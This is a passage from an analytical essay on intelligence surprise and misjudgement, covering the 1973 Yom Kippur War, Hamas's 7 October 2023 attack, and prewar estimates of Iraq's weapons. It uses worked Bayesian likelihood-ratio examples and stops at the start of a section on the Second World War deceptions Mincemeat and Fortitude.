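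## Yom Kippur 1973 and 7 October 2023: surprise despite excellent sources

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. On 7 October 2023, the Palestinian group Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostage. Israel had a spy close to Egypt's president before the 1973 attack and a copy of Hamas's plan before the 2023 attack.

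### The conception

In 1973 Israel's small regular army had to hold the borders until reservists could reach the front, which took two days or more. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had promised at least 48 hours' warning. His analysts relied on a theory that Israelis call "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel and cripple its air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

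The conception was originally based on good intelligence. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser and an aide to his successor, Anwar Sadat, had volunteered to spy for Israel in 1970. Documents he supplied showed Sadat asking Moscow for such weapons and treating them as a condition for war. But in October 1972 Sadat told his generals to prepare for a limited war without them. Egypt's army would cross the canal and stay within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles, so it wouldn't need to defeat the Israeli air force. Zeira's analysts kept applying the conditions that Sadat had dropped.

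Analysts could explain away a lot of contrary evidence without giving up the conception. They attributed Egypt's massing of troops at the canal to an exercise. When Syria moved armour forward in September 1973, they thought Syria feared an Israeli attack, which was plausible because Israel had just shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft in one air battle.

An alert in the spring of 1973 had strengthened the theory. Egypt moved forces towards the canal, and Marwan and other sources warned of war. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, called up some reservists and sped up purchases and fortification work. This cost around $10 million by the lowest estimates. No attack came, perhaps because Sadat postponed it for reasons unrelated to the alert, but many Israelis concluded that Zeira had been right and Elazar had wasted the money.

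### The last two weeks

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian units had moved into attack positions under cover of an exercise. She asked whether Syria would fight without Egypt, and Hussein said he expected the two to cooperate. Meir's advisers already knew about the Syrian deployment, and they judged Hussein's opinion about Egypt by the conception.

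Egypt began a large exercise on 1 October. It had called up and released reservists about twenty times that year, so analysts could learn little from another call-up. It also announced that officers could take leave for a pilgrimage to Mecca, and sent some reservists home two days before the attack. Most Egyptian prisoners later said they had learned only on the morning of 6 October that they were going to war, so even a well-placed Israeli source in an Egyptian battalion could have honestly reported that it was on an exercise.

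In the days before the 1973 attack, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two reports arguing that Egypt's exercise disguised preparations for an all-out assault (Jones and Pinfold, 2025, *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*). His superior didn't pass them on.

The evidence became much stronger on 4 October, when the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, and Israeli aircraft photographed an unprecedented build-up at the canal. The next day Zeira's analysts wrote a long paper listing many signs of an attack. They still concluded that war was unlikely, because they saw no change in how Egypt judged the balance of forces.

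Zeira also had "special means" of collecting intelligence in Egypt (Ilnai, 2026, *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*). He declined to activate them in case the Egyptians found them, although the commander of the interception unit urged him to. Elazar reportedly believed that they were working and took their silence as reassurance. Because they were switched off, they would have been silent whether or not Egypt was about to attack, so their silence had a likelihood ratio of 1.

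Marwan telephoned his handler on the night of 4 October to warn of war, and Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, flew to London to meet him. Before 4 a.m. on 6 October, Israel received Zamir's message that Egypt and Syria would attack at sunset that day. Meir approved a large mobilisation a few hours later but refused to let the air force strike first because she feared losing American support. The attack began shortly before 2 p.m., when most reservists were still far from the front. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

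### Whether Marwan was a double agent

Zeira later argued that Marwan had worked for Egypt all along. On this view, Egypt used him to plant the conception, then let him give a warning that came too late and named the wrong hour, so that Israel would keep trusting him. Marwan had also warned of wars that didn't happen. After he died in a fall from his London balcony in 2007, Egypt gave him a grand funeral and President Hosni Mubarak called him a patriot.

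Zamir and the historian Uri Bar-Joseph argue that Marwan was a genuine source, and the evidence mostly supports them. The conception was true when he reported it, so Egypt didn't need a double agent to plant it. The false alarms fit Sadat's habit of setting dates and postponing them. Egypt and Syria settled on 2 p.m. only a few days before the attack, and Marwan may not have heard. The Egyptian state also had good reason to honour him whatever it believed, because otherwise it would have had to admit that a president's son-in-law had sold its war plans.

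The best evidence that Marwan was genuine is his warning, which gave the right date for a war that depended on surprise. A controller who saves a double agent for the moment of highest stakes, as Axelrod recommends, does so to lie at that moment. If a genuine spy would have given such a warning half the time and a double agent 5% of the time, it has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of Marwan being genuine. Ten hours' notice gave Israel time to start mobilising and to prepare units on the Golan, where the fighting was very close, although a controller might have expected it to be too short to matter. Zeira also has a personal stake in calling Marwan a double agent, because Zeira's own mistake would be partly excused by a brilliant Egyptian deception.

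### What a better analyst could have said in 1973

A government commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, investigated the failure. It found that military intelligence had plenty of warning signs but misread them because it clung to the conception, and that Zeira's promise of 48 hours' warning had given the army a false sense of security. It recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and three other intelligence officers, but cleared Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility. It also criticised Zeira for protecting the special means, writing that sources that nobody will use when they are needed "lose all value".

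The commission's finding that the signs were ample depends on how sure the analysts could reasonably have been of the conception. Suppose that on 4 October an analyst was 80% sure the conception still held, which would rule out an attack, and thought that if it didn't, the build-up had a 10% chance of ending in one. The overall chance of an attack was then 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that the photographs were three times as likely before an attack as during an exercise, and the Soviet evacuation 25 times as likely. If the two were independent, they would raise the odds to 75 to 49, a probability of about 60%. An analyst who had been 99% sure of the conception would have reached only 7% from the same evidence.

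These ratios are guesses made with hindsight. The Soviet families might have left because of another quarrel between Cairo and Moscow, since Sadat had expelled thousands of Soviet advisers the year before. Even so, the calculation suggests that the main error was too much confidence in the conception, not a failure to notice particular signs. The evidence was also weaker in May, when there was no Soviet evacuation. The first analyst would have put the chance of an attack then at about 6%, so the fact that none came was a poor reason to relax in the autumn.

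Predicting the exact day of the attack would have been harder. The speed of the evacuation suggested that war was days away, not weeks, so an analyst might have given 6 October a 15% or 20% chance. Marwan supplied the date, which very few people knew and no analyst could have inferred from the photographs.

Israel's leaders would probably have acted on a better estimate. Elazar had mobilised against Zeira's advice in May, and on 5 October he put the regular army on its highest alert although Zeira still thought war unlikely. That evening Israeli codebreakers read a message in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow explained the evacuation by saying Egypt and Syria were about to go to war. Elazar didn't see it until the next morning, and later said he would have called up the reserves if he had seen it sooner. Mobilising a day earlier would have been expensive if no attack came, but the expense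 would have been trivial compared with the losses in the war.

### Jericho Wall

Hamas seized control of Gaza in 2007. Yahya Sinwar, who led Hamas there from 2017, wanted to overrun the Israeli army division guarding the border and then attack the towns behind it. Raad Saad, the head of operations in Hamas's military wing, turned this idea into a plan that Israeli intelligence called Jericho Wall.

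Accounts differ over when Israel learned of Hamas's attack plan. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that the summary of an inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, dates the first version to 2018 and a second to 2022. JNS, a news agency, mentions only 2022 in its report on the army's inquiry. Ynetnews' *Jericho Wall* largely resolves the difference. It describes the 2018 material as conceptual and says military intelligence obtained a more detailed operational version in May 2022. It also reports that some senior officers who read the later version weren't told that Israel had discovered the plan's core four years earlier.

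Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*, reports the army's finding that Hamas considered carrying out the plan in May 2021 and that military intelligence was then unaware of it. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of the account. The army may have meant that intelligence was unaware of the detailed plan, or that it didn't know Hamas was thinking of using it. Analysts may also have forgotten the 2018 document.

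Whether political leaders were told about Jericho Wall is still disputed. Jones and Pinfold wrote in 2025 that no evidence had emerged that they were. Bergman and Rubovich (2026), in *The Document Netanyahu Published Is Full of Lies and Distortions*, say the plan did reach Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, contradicting the 55-page account he released. Ynetnews reports that the plan reached him in 2018, when it was still vague.

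The plan's age mattered because many armies have unrealistic plans on file, but an armed group that keeps improving one for four years, and trains for it, probably intends to carry it out. Sources familiar with the army's later discussions told Ynetnews that commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known the plan's history.

Most senior officers thought Jericho Wall was a guide to building up Hamas's forces. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it only twice in 2022. That November, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages spent one page on a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid" rather than an invasion. The command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points. According to JNS, about 5,500 people crossed through 114 breaches on 7 October.

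The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, hadn't heard of Jericho Wall until after the attack, although he had previously led both military intelligence and Southern Command. Shlomi Binder, who ran the army's Operations Division, hadn't heard of it either, so neither man could have recognised signs of the plan. Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that Binder was instead briefed on a scenario with at most two infiltrations and 70 attackers.

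### The sergeant's warning

A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, matched Hamas's exercises to its attack plan. The officer, whom press reports call V or W, told her superiors that Hamas's forces had practised the assault and would know what to do "when the order comes". According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary to him.

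She tried again in late September 2023 after noticing unusual activity. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer* reports that the division's intelligence officer called a raid unlikely and put off discussing it until after the Jewish festival of Sukkot, which ended the day before Hamas attacked.

Young women conscripts who watched the border through cameras had noticed similar things. Months before the attack, one of them, Noa Melman, wrote three reports about unusual training close to the fence, according to Jones and Pinfold. Others filmed Hamas fighters practising on mock-ups of Israeli tanks and border posts. Senior officers thought the training was meant to maintain skills and morale, which it would have done even if it was also preparation for an attack.

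In her warning, the sergeant mainly showed that Hamas could carry out the plan and argued that it was determined to. She was right, and the warning was very important. But the order to attack may not yet have been given when she wrote, and her evidence couldn't establish when the attack would come.

### Hamas's pretence of restraint

Hamas encouraged the belief that it wanted calm. It stayed out of Israel's fighting with another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023, and appeared to care most about work permits and money for Gaza. Captured documents described in Walla's *Hamas's Deception Plan* (2026) show that this was partly a deliberate effort to persuade Israel that Hamas was deterred and preferred an economic arrangement. Hamas also drew attention to the West Bank and disguised its preparations as exercises.

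Restraint is an effective form of deception because it requires few lies. Hamas did stay out of the fighting, and Israeli analysts counted this as strong evidence of peaceful intentions, although a group saving its forces for a bigger attack would also have held back.

There was also a serious argument that Hamas was deterred. Saad, who had designed the attack, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. Sinwar removed him from his post. An Israeli analyst who thought an attack would be disastrous for Hamas therefore agreed with Saad, but was wrong to expect that this would deter Sinwar.

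In mid-September Sinwar sent Israel a message through a Palestinian intermediary, Sufian Abu Zaida. In the version quoted in *Sinwar's note 22 days before Oct. 7 revealed* (Halabi, 2026), he promised an "earthquake" in the prisoner negotiations before the end of the month and told the Israelis to prepare to empty their prisons. Shin Bet called a special meeting about it. Israel had just learned that Iran had suggested Hamas take over negotiations for Elizabeth Tsurkov, an Israeli researcher held captive in Iraq, and the message seemed to fit that suggestion. According to i24NEWS's *How Sinwar's secret message before October 7 was misread by Israeli intelligence* (2026), nobody at the meeting offered another interpretation.

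A better analyst should have considered that Sinwar might be planning to take many hostages. In 2011 Israel had freed more than a thousand prisoners, including Sinwar, in exchange for one captured soldier. One researcher held by a different group in Iraq was unlikely to get Israel to empty its prisons, but a large group of new hostages might. This reading had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, which would have been a good reason to re-examine Jericho Wall. Still, Sinwar might have been boasting, and nothing of the kind had happened by the end of September.

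That month the Israeli army set up "red teams" to challenge the prevailing view of Hamas. The Agranat Commission had recommended more independent analysis after the 1973 war for much the same reason. But the teams agreed with the prevailing view, reporting at the end of September that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and didn't want escalation.

### The last night

According to Shin Bet's inquiry, Hamas began activating Israeli SIM cards in Gaza on the evening of 5 October and had activated 45 by two hours before the attack. Fighters would need them to use phones inside Israel. On the evening of 6 October, Shin Bet told military intelligence about the activations, and military intelligence alerted Southern Command.

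According to The Jerusalem Post's chronology, at about midnight Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, and his intelligence chief considered a drill, an unspecified minor attack and a local infiltration by at most dozens of fighters, but not a mass invasion. At 3:03 a.m. Shin Bet warned the other security agencies that the SIM cards, along with other signs, might indicate an attack.

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes the army's findings about that night. Analysts found a separate innocent explanation for each of five signs, usually because something similar had happened before. They also thought Hamas might be on alert because leaked details of a cabinet meeting had made it fear an Israeli assassination. That explanation resembles the one Zeira's analysts gave for Syria's deployment.

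Halevi's aides woke him at about 3:20. Ilnai reports that he wrote himself a note that began "Do not think this is nothing" and listed a sea landing and an attack through a known tunnel as his main worries. On a call shortly afterwards, Finkelman told him that everyone considered the chance of an attack in the coming hours very low, almost zero. Halevi ordered a few reinforcements and told Finkelman to be ready in the morning, but he and other senior officers wanted to avoid any visible movement that would reveal how Israel knew about the SIM cards. Binder asked a senior air force officer to do nothing conspicuous, and the officer went back to sleep.

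Summaries went to the phones of the military secretaries of Netanyahu and Defence Minister Yoav Gallant. Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* notes that nobody checked whether the secretaries had read them, and both politicians slept until the attack began at 6:29.

### How likely an attack could have looked

The SIM cards' value as a warning depended on how often Hamas had activated them before. Officers said that night that it happened every few weeks, but according to Shin Bet's inquiry, agents dismissed the 45 cards because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the previous year. Both accounts could be true if Hamas often activated a few cards at a time but rarely as many as 45.

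Suppose an analyst who took Jericho Wall seriously gave an attack on that holiday morning a 1% chance before hearing about the SIM cards, and thought Hamas would activate them before 90% of attacks. If Hamas also activated them on one ordinary night in 20, the likelihood ratio is 18 and the probability of an attack rises to about 15%. If an activation this large had happened on only one other night in the past year, the ratio is over 300 and the probability is about 77%. A quick search of the records for earlier activations would therefore have been more useful than another hour of debate.

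The precedent itself may have been misleading. An excerpt from the army's findings published by Ynetnews says that Hamas first planned to attack during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022, almost exactly a year before it did, and again at Passover in 2023. Another Ynetnews account says Hamas nearly attacked around Passover and Independence Day in 2022 and 2023. If the 2022 activation was part of preparations that Hamas then called off, the analysts were reassured by an earlier attempt at the same attack. They couldn't have known this at the time, but an analyst who had studied the plan might have suspected it.

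The other signs would have raised the estimate less than the same number of independent signs, since one large exercise could have produced several of them. Some signs were reassuring, including an unusually quiet border that Friday after weeks of riots. A fair estimate at 3 a.m. might have been anywhere from 10% to 50%, which is higher than the "almost zero" given by the army's analysts.

### Plain or ambiguous intentions

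Hanauer and Connell think the warning was plain. They argue that junior analysts connected the evidence but leaders refused to see the connections. A committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's own investigations, reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. It wrote that the surprise did not result from "a lack of information" and that the intelligence Israel had "could and should have led to an alert" (quoted in Lappin, 2025, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*).

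That is convincing about the plan but less so about the date. The army's report of February 2025 acknowledged that Israel did not fully understand Hamas's goals or how it made decisions, according to Saudi Gazette's *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas attack* (2025). Shin Bet had few spies in Gaza after Hamas uncovered an Israeli operation there in 2018. Unit 8200 concentrated on senior leaders and had stopped monitoring lower-ranking fighters, so it missed thousands of them preparing that night. One fighter, captured later, said he had phoned his commander to say he was going back for a forgotten grenade launcher.

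Hamas's intentions may also have been unsettled for much of that time. It had postponed the attack at least twice, and i24NEWS reports a later Israeli view that Sinwar's message in September was an attempt to extract concessions while he delayed again. If so, an analyst in mid-September faced both a secret, what Hamas had planned, and a mystery, whether it would go ahead. By the night of 6 October Hamas had decided, and only the secret remained, shared with hundreds of fighters and then thousands. Israel failed to collect that intelligence because it had chosen not to listen to the fighters, having wrongly inferred that they weren't dangerous.

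The way agencies divided the work made inference worse. The army's inquiry concluded that an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had seen all the information that night. In July 2026 Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the army had handled Jericho Wall, criticised a different weakness. According to Israel National News, he was shocked that some units had expected speech-to-text software to replace listeners who understood Arabic and the speakers' culture. The words alone might not have shown that a seemingly routine conversation was unusual. Israel still had no state commission of inquiry that October (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*), so nobody has examined the army, Shin Bet and the government together.

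Bar-Joseph says in *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) that many people in military intelligence saw the danger in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. A better analyst in 1973 would have had allies and a chief of staff who was already inclined to act. In 2023 the same analyst would have had to persuade officers whose own red teams had just confirmed the accepted view, and a government that had spent years paying for calm in Gaza.

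A higher estimate on the last night might still have changed a lot. The Gaza Division had only 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday. A senior officer told Israel Hayom (2024) that if the army had known even 5% of what Hamas intended, "we would have scrambled everyone". Binder has argued that a full meeting of the general staff wouldn't have changed the outcome, and there was probably too little time to bring in large reinforcements. But soldiers who were awake, armed and in position at 6:29 would have been much harder to overrun, and the army's inquiry found that the army could have raised readiness without exposing its sources.

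Hamas might also have noticed the preparations and postponed again, as officers trying to protect the source feared. Another delay would have spared the border towns that morning, and the army would probably have recorded the alert as a false alarm.

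## Iraq's missing weapons: inferring that something is absent

Before they invaded Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments expected to find chemical and biological weapons that didn't exist. This was the opposite of failing to foresee a surprise attack. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and after losing the Gulf War in 1991 it hid much of its weapons work from UN inspectors. The inspectors left in 1998 and returned only in November 2002, so for four years analysts had to judge from a distance whether Iraq still had anything to hide.

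### What the estimates claimed

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes. The agencies thought Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, though they had little specific information about the stockpile. They judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of these programmes, which made it easy to assume that any missing evidence had been hidden.

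British analysts were more cautious in private than their government was in public. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee called its intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) describes how the government then published a dossier in September based largely on the committee's assessments. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

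After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, questioned its officials and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. The only chemical weapons the group recovered dated from before the Gulf War. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to President Bush, notes that the agencies were right about little except Iraq's missiles, which did exceed the UN's range limit.

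### What each piece of evidence was worth

Iraq's record was the best reason for suspicion. Before the Gulf War, American analysts thought that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and inspectors then discovered that it had been much closer to having one. Iraq didn't admit making biological weapons until 1995, the year that Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes for his father-in-law Saddam Hussein, defected to Jordan. It then declared more than 30,000 litres of biological agent. An analyst who knew this history could reasonably have started with an 80% chance that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons. But Kamil also told the inspectors, correctly, that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

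The inspectors couldn't account for all the weapons Iraq had once made. If Iraq had kept some, gaps in the accounting would have been, say, 95% likely. But Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, and PBS (2004) reports that Saddam's regime took care not to keep written records. Gaps were therefore perhaps 80% likely even if Iraq had disarmed, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

The main evidence of a nuclear programme was a purchase of aluminium tubes. In March 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was seeking high-strength alloy tubes. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets, and their dimensions and alloy exactly matched those of the tubes in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

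All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in centrifuges, and many analysts took this as evidence that Iraq was restarting its programme. They should also have asked whether Iraq would have wanted the tubes without a nuclear programme. If Iraq had a 50% chance of buying them for rockets without a nuclear programme, and a 55% chance of buying them with one, the purchase was only 1.1 times as likely with a programme as without. CIA analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story, but Iraq would have given the same explanation whether or not it was true.

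Analysts could have settled much of the dispute over whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges in 2002. The US Army's experts told the CIA that the tubes were a poor fit for rockets, but they didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, even though the Department of Energy had circulated them a year earlier. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

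The agencies were also slow to examine documents that the American embassy in Rome received in October 2002, which described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq, recognised them as forgeries as soon as it reviewed them. One gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

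To assess Iraq's chemical weapons, analysts relied heavily on satellite photographs, in which they saw increasing activity at suspected sites. They didn't know that the United States had started photographing those sites more often. More photographs would show more trucks whether or not activity had increased.

### Curveball

Most of the evidence for biological weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who had arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999, according to the National Security Archive. The Germans wouldn't let the Americans question him, but between January 2000 and September 2001 the Pentagon distributed almost 100 reports based on his account.

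An exile with inside knowledge might have come forward 30% of the time if the laboratories existed, and one of the many Iraqis seeking asylum might have invented such a story 15% of the time if they didn't. Curveball's account was therefore twice as likely if the laboratories existed, and a hundred reports from him don't raise that ratio. The agencies told policymakers that they had multiple sources. An analyst who began with even odds and counted four independent sources, each with a ratio of 2, would reach 94%, while one who counted only Curveball would reach 67%. The other three sources had provided one report each, and the Pentagon had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002.

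There were also warnings about Curveball himself. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he reported. That autumn a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be making things up. These doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

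Travel records and relatives later showed that Curveball was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the laboratories. A better analyst couldn't have known that, but the wall and the warnings were in the file and would have justified a likelihood ratio close to 1. The analyst would then have kept the agencies' earlier view that Iraq could have biological weapons, because one man's lie about mobile laboratories isn't evidence that Iraq had disarmed.

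### What an empty search shows

Suppose Iraq could conceal weapons well enough that a search would miss them nine times in ten. A search would then have a 90% chance of finding nothing if Iraq had weapons and a 100% chance if it had none, so an empty search multiplies the odds that Iraq has weapons by 0.9. An analyst who starts out 80% confident that Iraq has weapons, or at odds of 4 to 1, moves to odds of 3.6 to 1, or about 78%.

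After n independent searches that find nothing, the odds are 4 × 0.9ⁿ. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so 0.9ⁿ must fall to one sixteenth or less, which takes 27 searches. If the concealer could defeat an inspector only half the time, four searches would be enough.

A search that finds nothing can never make it more likely that weapons exist, because inspectors are certain to find nothing if there are none. Yet a CIA memorandum to a senior policymaker said that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile laboratories were "well hidden". The mistake is easy to make because empty searches do make it more likely that any weapons that exist are well hidden.

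Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors looking for chemical, biological and missile programmes carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found missiles that exceeded the range limit and some empty chemical warheads, but no chemical or biological weapons. If the inspections had been independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, the chance that Iraq had such weapons would have fallen below one in 10³². Nobody should have been that sure, because many inspections shared the same weaknesses.

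Bad tips are one such weakness. Suppose the analyst thinks that if Iraq has weapons, there is a 50% chance that the tips about where to look are worthless. Each search has a 10% chance of finding something if the tips are good, and no chance if they are worthless. After 27 empty searches, the probability that Iraq has weapons has fallen only from 80% to 68%, and more searches based on those tips can never bring it below two-thirds. The probability that Iraq has weapons in places the tips don't mention has risen from 40% to 64%. To learn more, the inspectors would need to choose sites in another way or interview the scientists.

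The return of the inspectors was also evidence. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group in its final months, called it a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, according to PBS. If an Iraq with weapons would have let inspectors search freely 40% of the time, and a disarmed Iraq 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. An analyst who was 80% confident that Iraq had weapons would then be 67% confident, and 27 empty searches based on doubtful tips would lower the estimate to about 51%. The estimate should be somewhat higher, because a government that was sure of its hiding places might both admit inspectors and expect them to find nothing.

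Some evidence of cooperation looked like concealment. Powell's speech included an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a Pentagon study concluded American intelligence had misread the order. An army removing the last traces of an old programme might well give such an order.

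### Why Saddam hid an absence

Saddam had reasons to hide that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, whereas concealers usually hide something they have. He told an interrogator that he had left it unclear whether Iraq had the weapons to deter Iran, according to testimony by Duelfer published by the Acronym Institute. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had helped save Iraq in its war with Iran. But he also wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, which required convincing the inspectors that he had disarmed. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the survey group's report, concludes that he meant to keep the ability to rebuild the weapons once the sanctions ended.

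This account depends partly on what Saddam chose to tell his captors, and the investigators found no written plan, but it fits his behaviour. He may also have thought the bluff was safe because, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, he believed the CIA was far better at spying than it was. If he assumed that Washington already knew he had disarmed, he would have seen less need to prove it.

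RFE/RL reports that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether their country had weapons of mass destruction. An American spy among them might therefore have honestly reported that it did. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons, and the WMD Commission thought that doubts would have remained even if the United States had reached one of those advisers.

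### The inquiries

The WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments, according to the Arms Control Association. It accepted that analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq, but found that they had come to presume Iraq had weapons and required proof that it did not. It blamed poor collection and analysis, and criticised the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

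In Britain, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found in July 2004 that too much reliance had been placed on dissident Iraqi sources. After the war, the intelligence services had to withdraw important reports as unreliable. The dossier had left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the evidence, according to RFE/RL (2004). Butler thought it should not have featured the claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. He found no deliberate distortion by politicians, and the American commission found no evidence of political pressure on analysts' judgments.

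Critics disputed the American finding about pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball's reliability. At least one of them reported these doubts after the invasion, so the episode is better evidence that the CIA resisted correction than that anyone dictated the estimate. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) argues that political pressure makes agencies less willing to revisit bold claims when contrary evidence appears.

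The political scientist Robert Jervis doubts that pressure explains the estimates, but thinks the approach of war helps explain why analysts didn't revise them. In *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017), he asks why neither country's analysts reconsidered in the last month before the invasion, when Iraq was cooperating and inspectors were finding nothing. He conjectures that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote, and essentially stopped doing serious, unbiased work.

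### Less certain, or different

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2011) argues that better analysis would have made the estimates less certain without fundamentally changing their conclusions. He thinks it made most sense to assume that Iraq had the weapons, given its past behaviour.

He is probably right about chemical and biological weapons in October 2002. No American agency formally dissented on whether Iraq had them. Scott Ritter, a former UN inspector, argued that year that inspectors had already destroyed 90% to 95% of Iraq's weapons capability and that Iraq couldn't easily have rebuilt it unnoticed. But even Ritter didn't claim to know that nothing was left. By March 2003 the assumption was much harder to justify, since an estimate near 50% no longer favours either answer.

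Jervis's argument is weaker for the nuclear programme. In December 2000 the agencies had seen no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to restart it, and they changed their minds mainly because of the tubes. If analysts had recognised the tubes as rocket parts, they could have kept their earlier conclusion.

The State Department's intelligence bureau came close to doing so. It found no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and called the reports of uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious". It accepted the Department of Energy's technical judgment that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and noted that Iraq was ordering them in very large quantities and making unusually little effort to hide the purchases. The IAEA's inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

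The Department of Energy nonetheless agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, citing the uranium reports and other purchases. One of its analysts later admitted to the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict that view. Roughly ten agencies each had one vote, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), and the government's best centrifuge experts were outvoted on a question in their own field.

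A less certain estimate that Iraq had the weapons might still have mattered. In a passage from *Superforecasting* quoted by Econlib (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggests that an estimate of 60% or 70% would not have satisfied members of Congress who wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt. One reader replied that anyone who found the danger intolerable at 100% would hardly change their mind at 60%. Another pointed out that the government could have waited for more evidence. This is the better objection to the invasion, because inspectors were adding evidence every week, and their findings were more useful to a government that was 60% sure than to one that was already certain.

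President Bush and Prime Minister Blair had little interest in waiting. Jervis writes that both believed Saddam would never change, and that neither seems to have thought Iraq could disarm under him. The timing of the invasion depended largely on military logistics, including the approach of hot weather. Both governments also ignored their analysts' correct warnings that Iraq would be very hard to govern after Saddam. According to a review published by the CIA, American policymakers apparently paid these warnings little attention.

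## Planned deception: Mincemeat, Fortitude and the record of 232 engagements

In 1943 and 1944 British intelligence ran two elaborate deceptions about where Allied armies would land in Europe. The planners supplied fragments from which German analysts would work out the false story for themselves.

### Mincemeat

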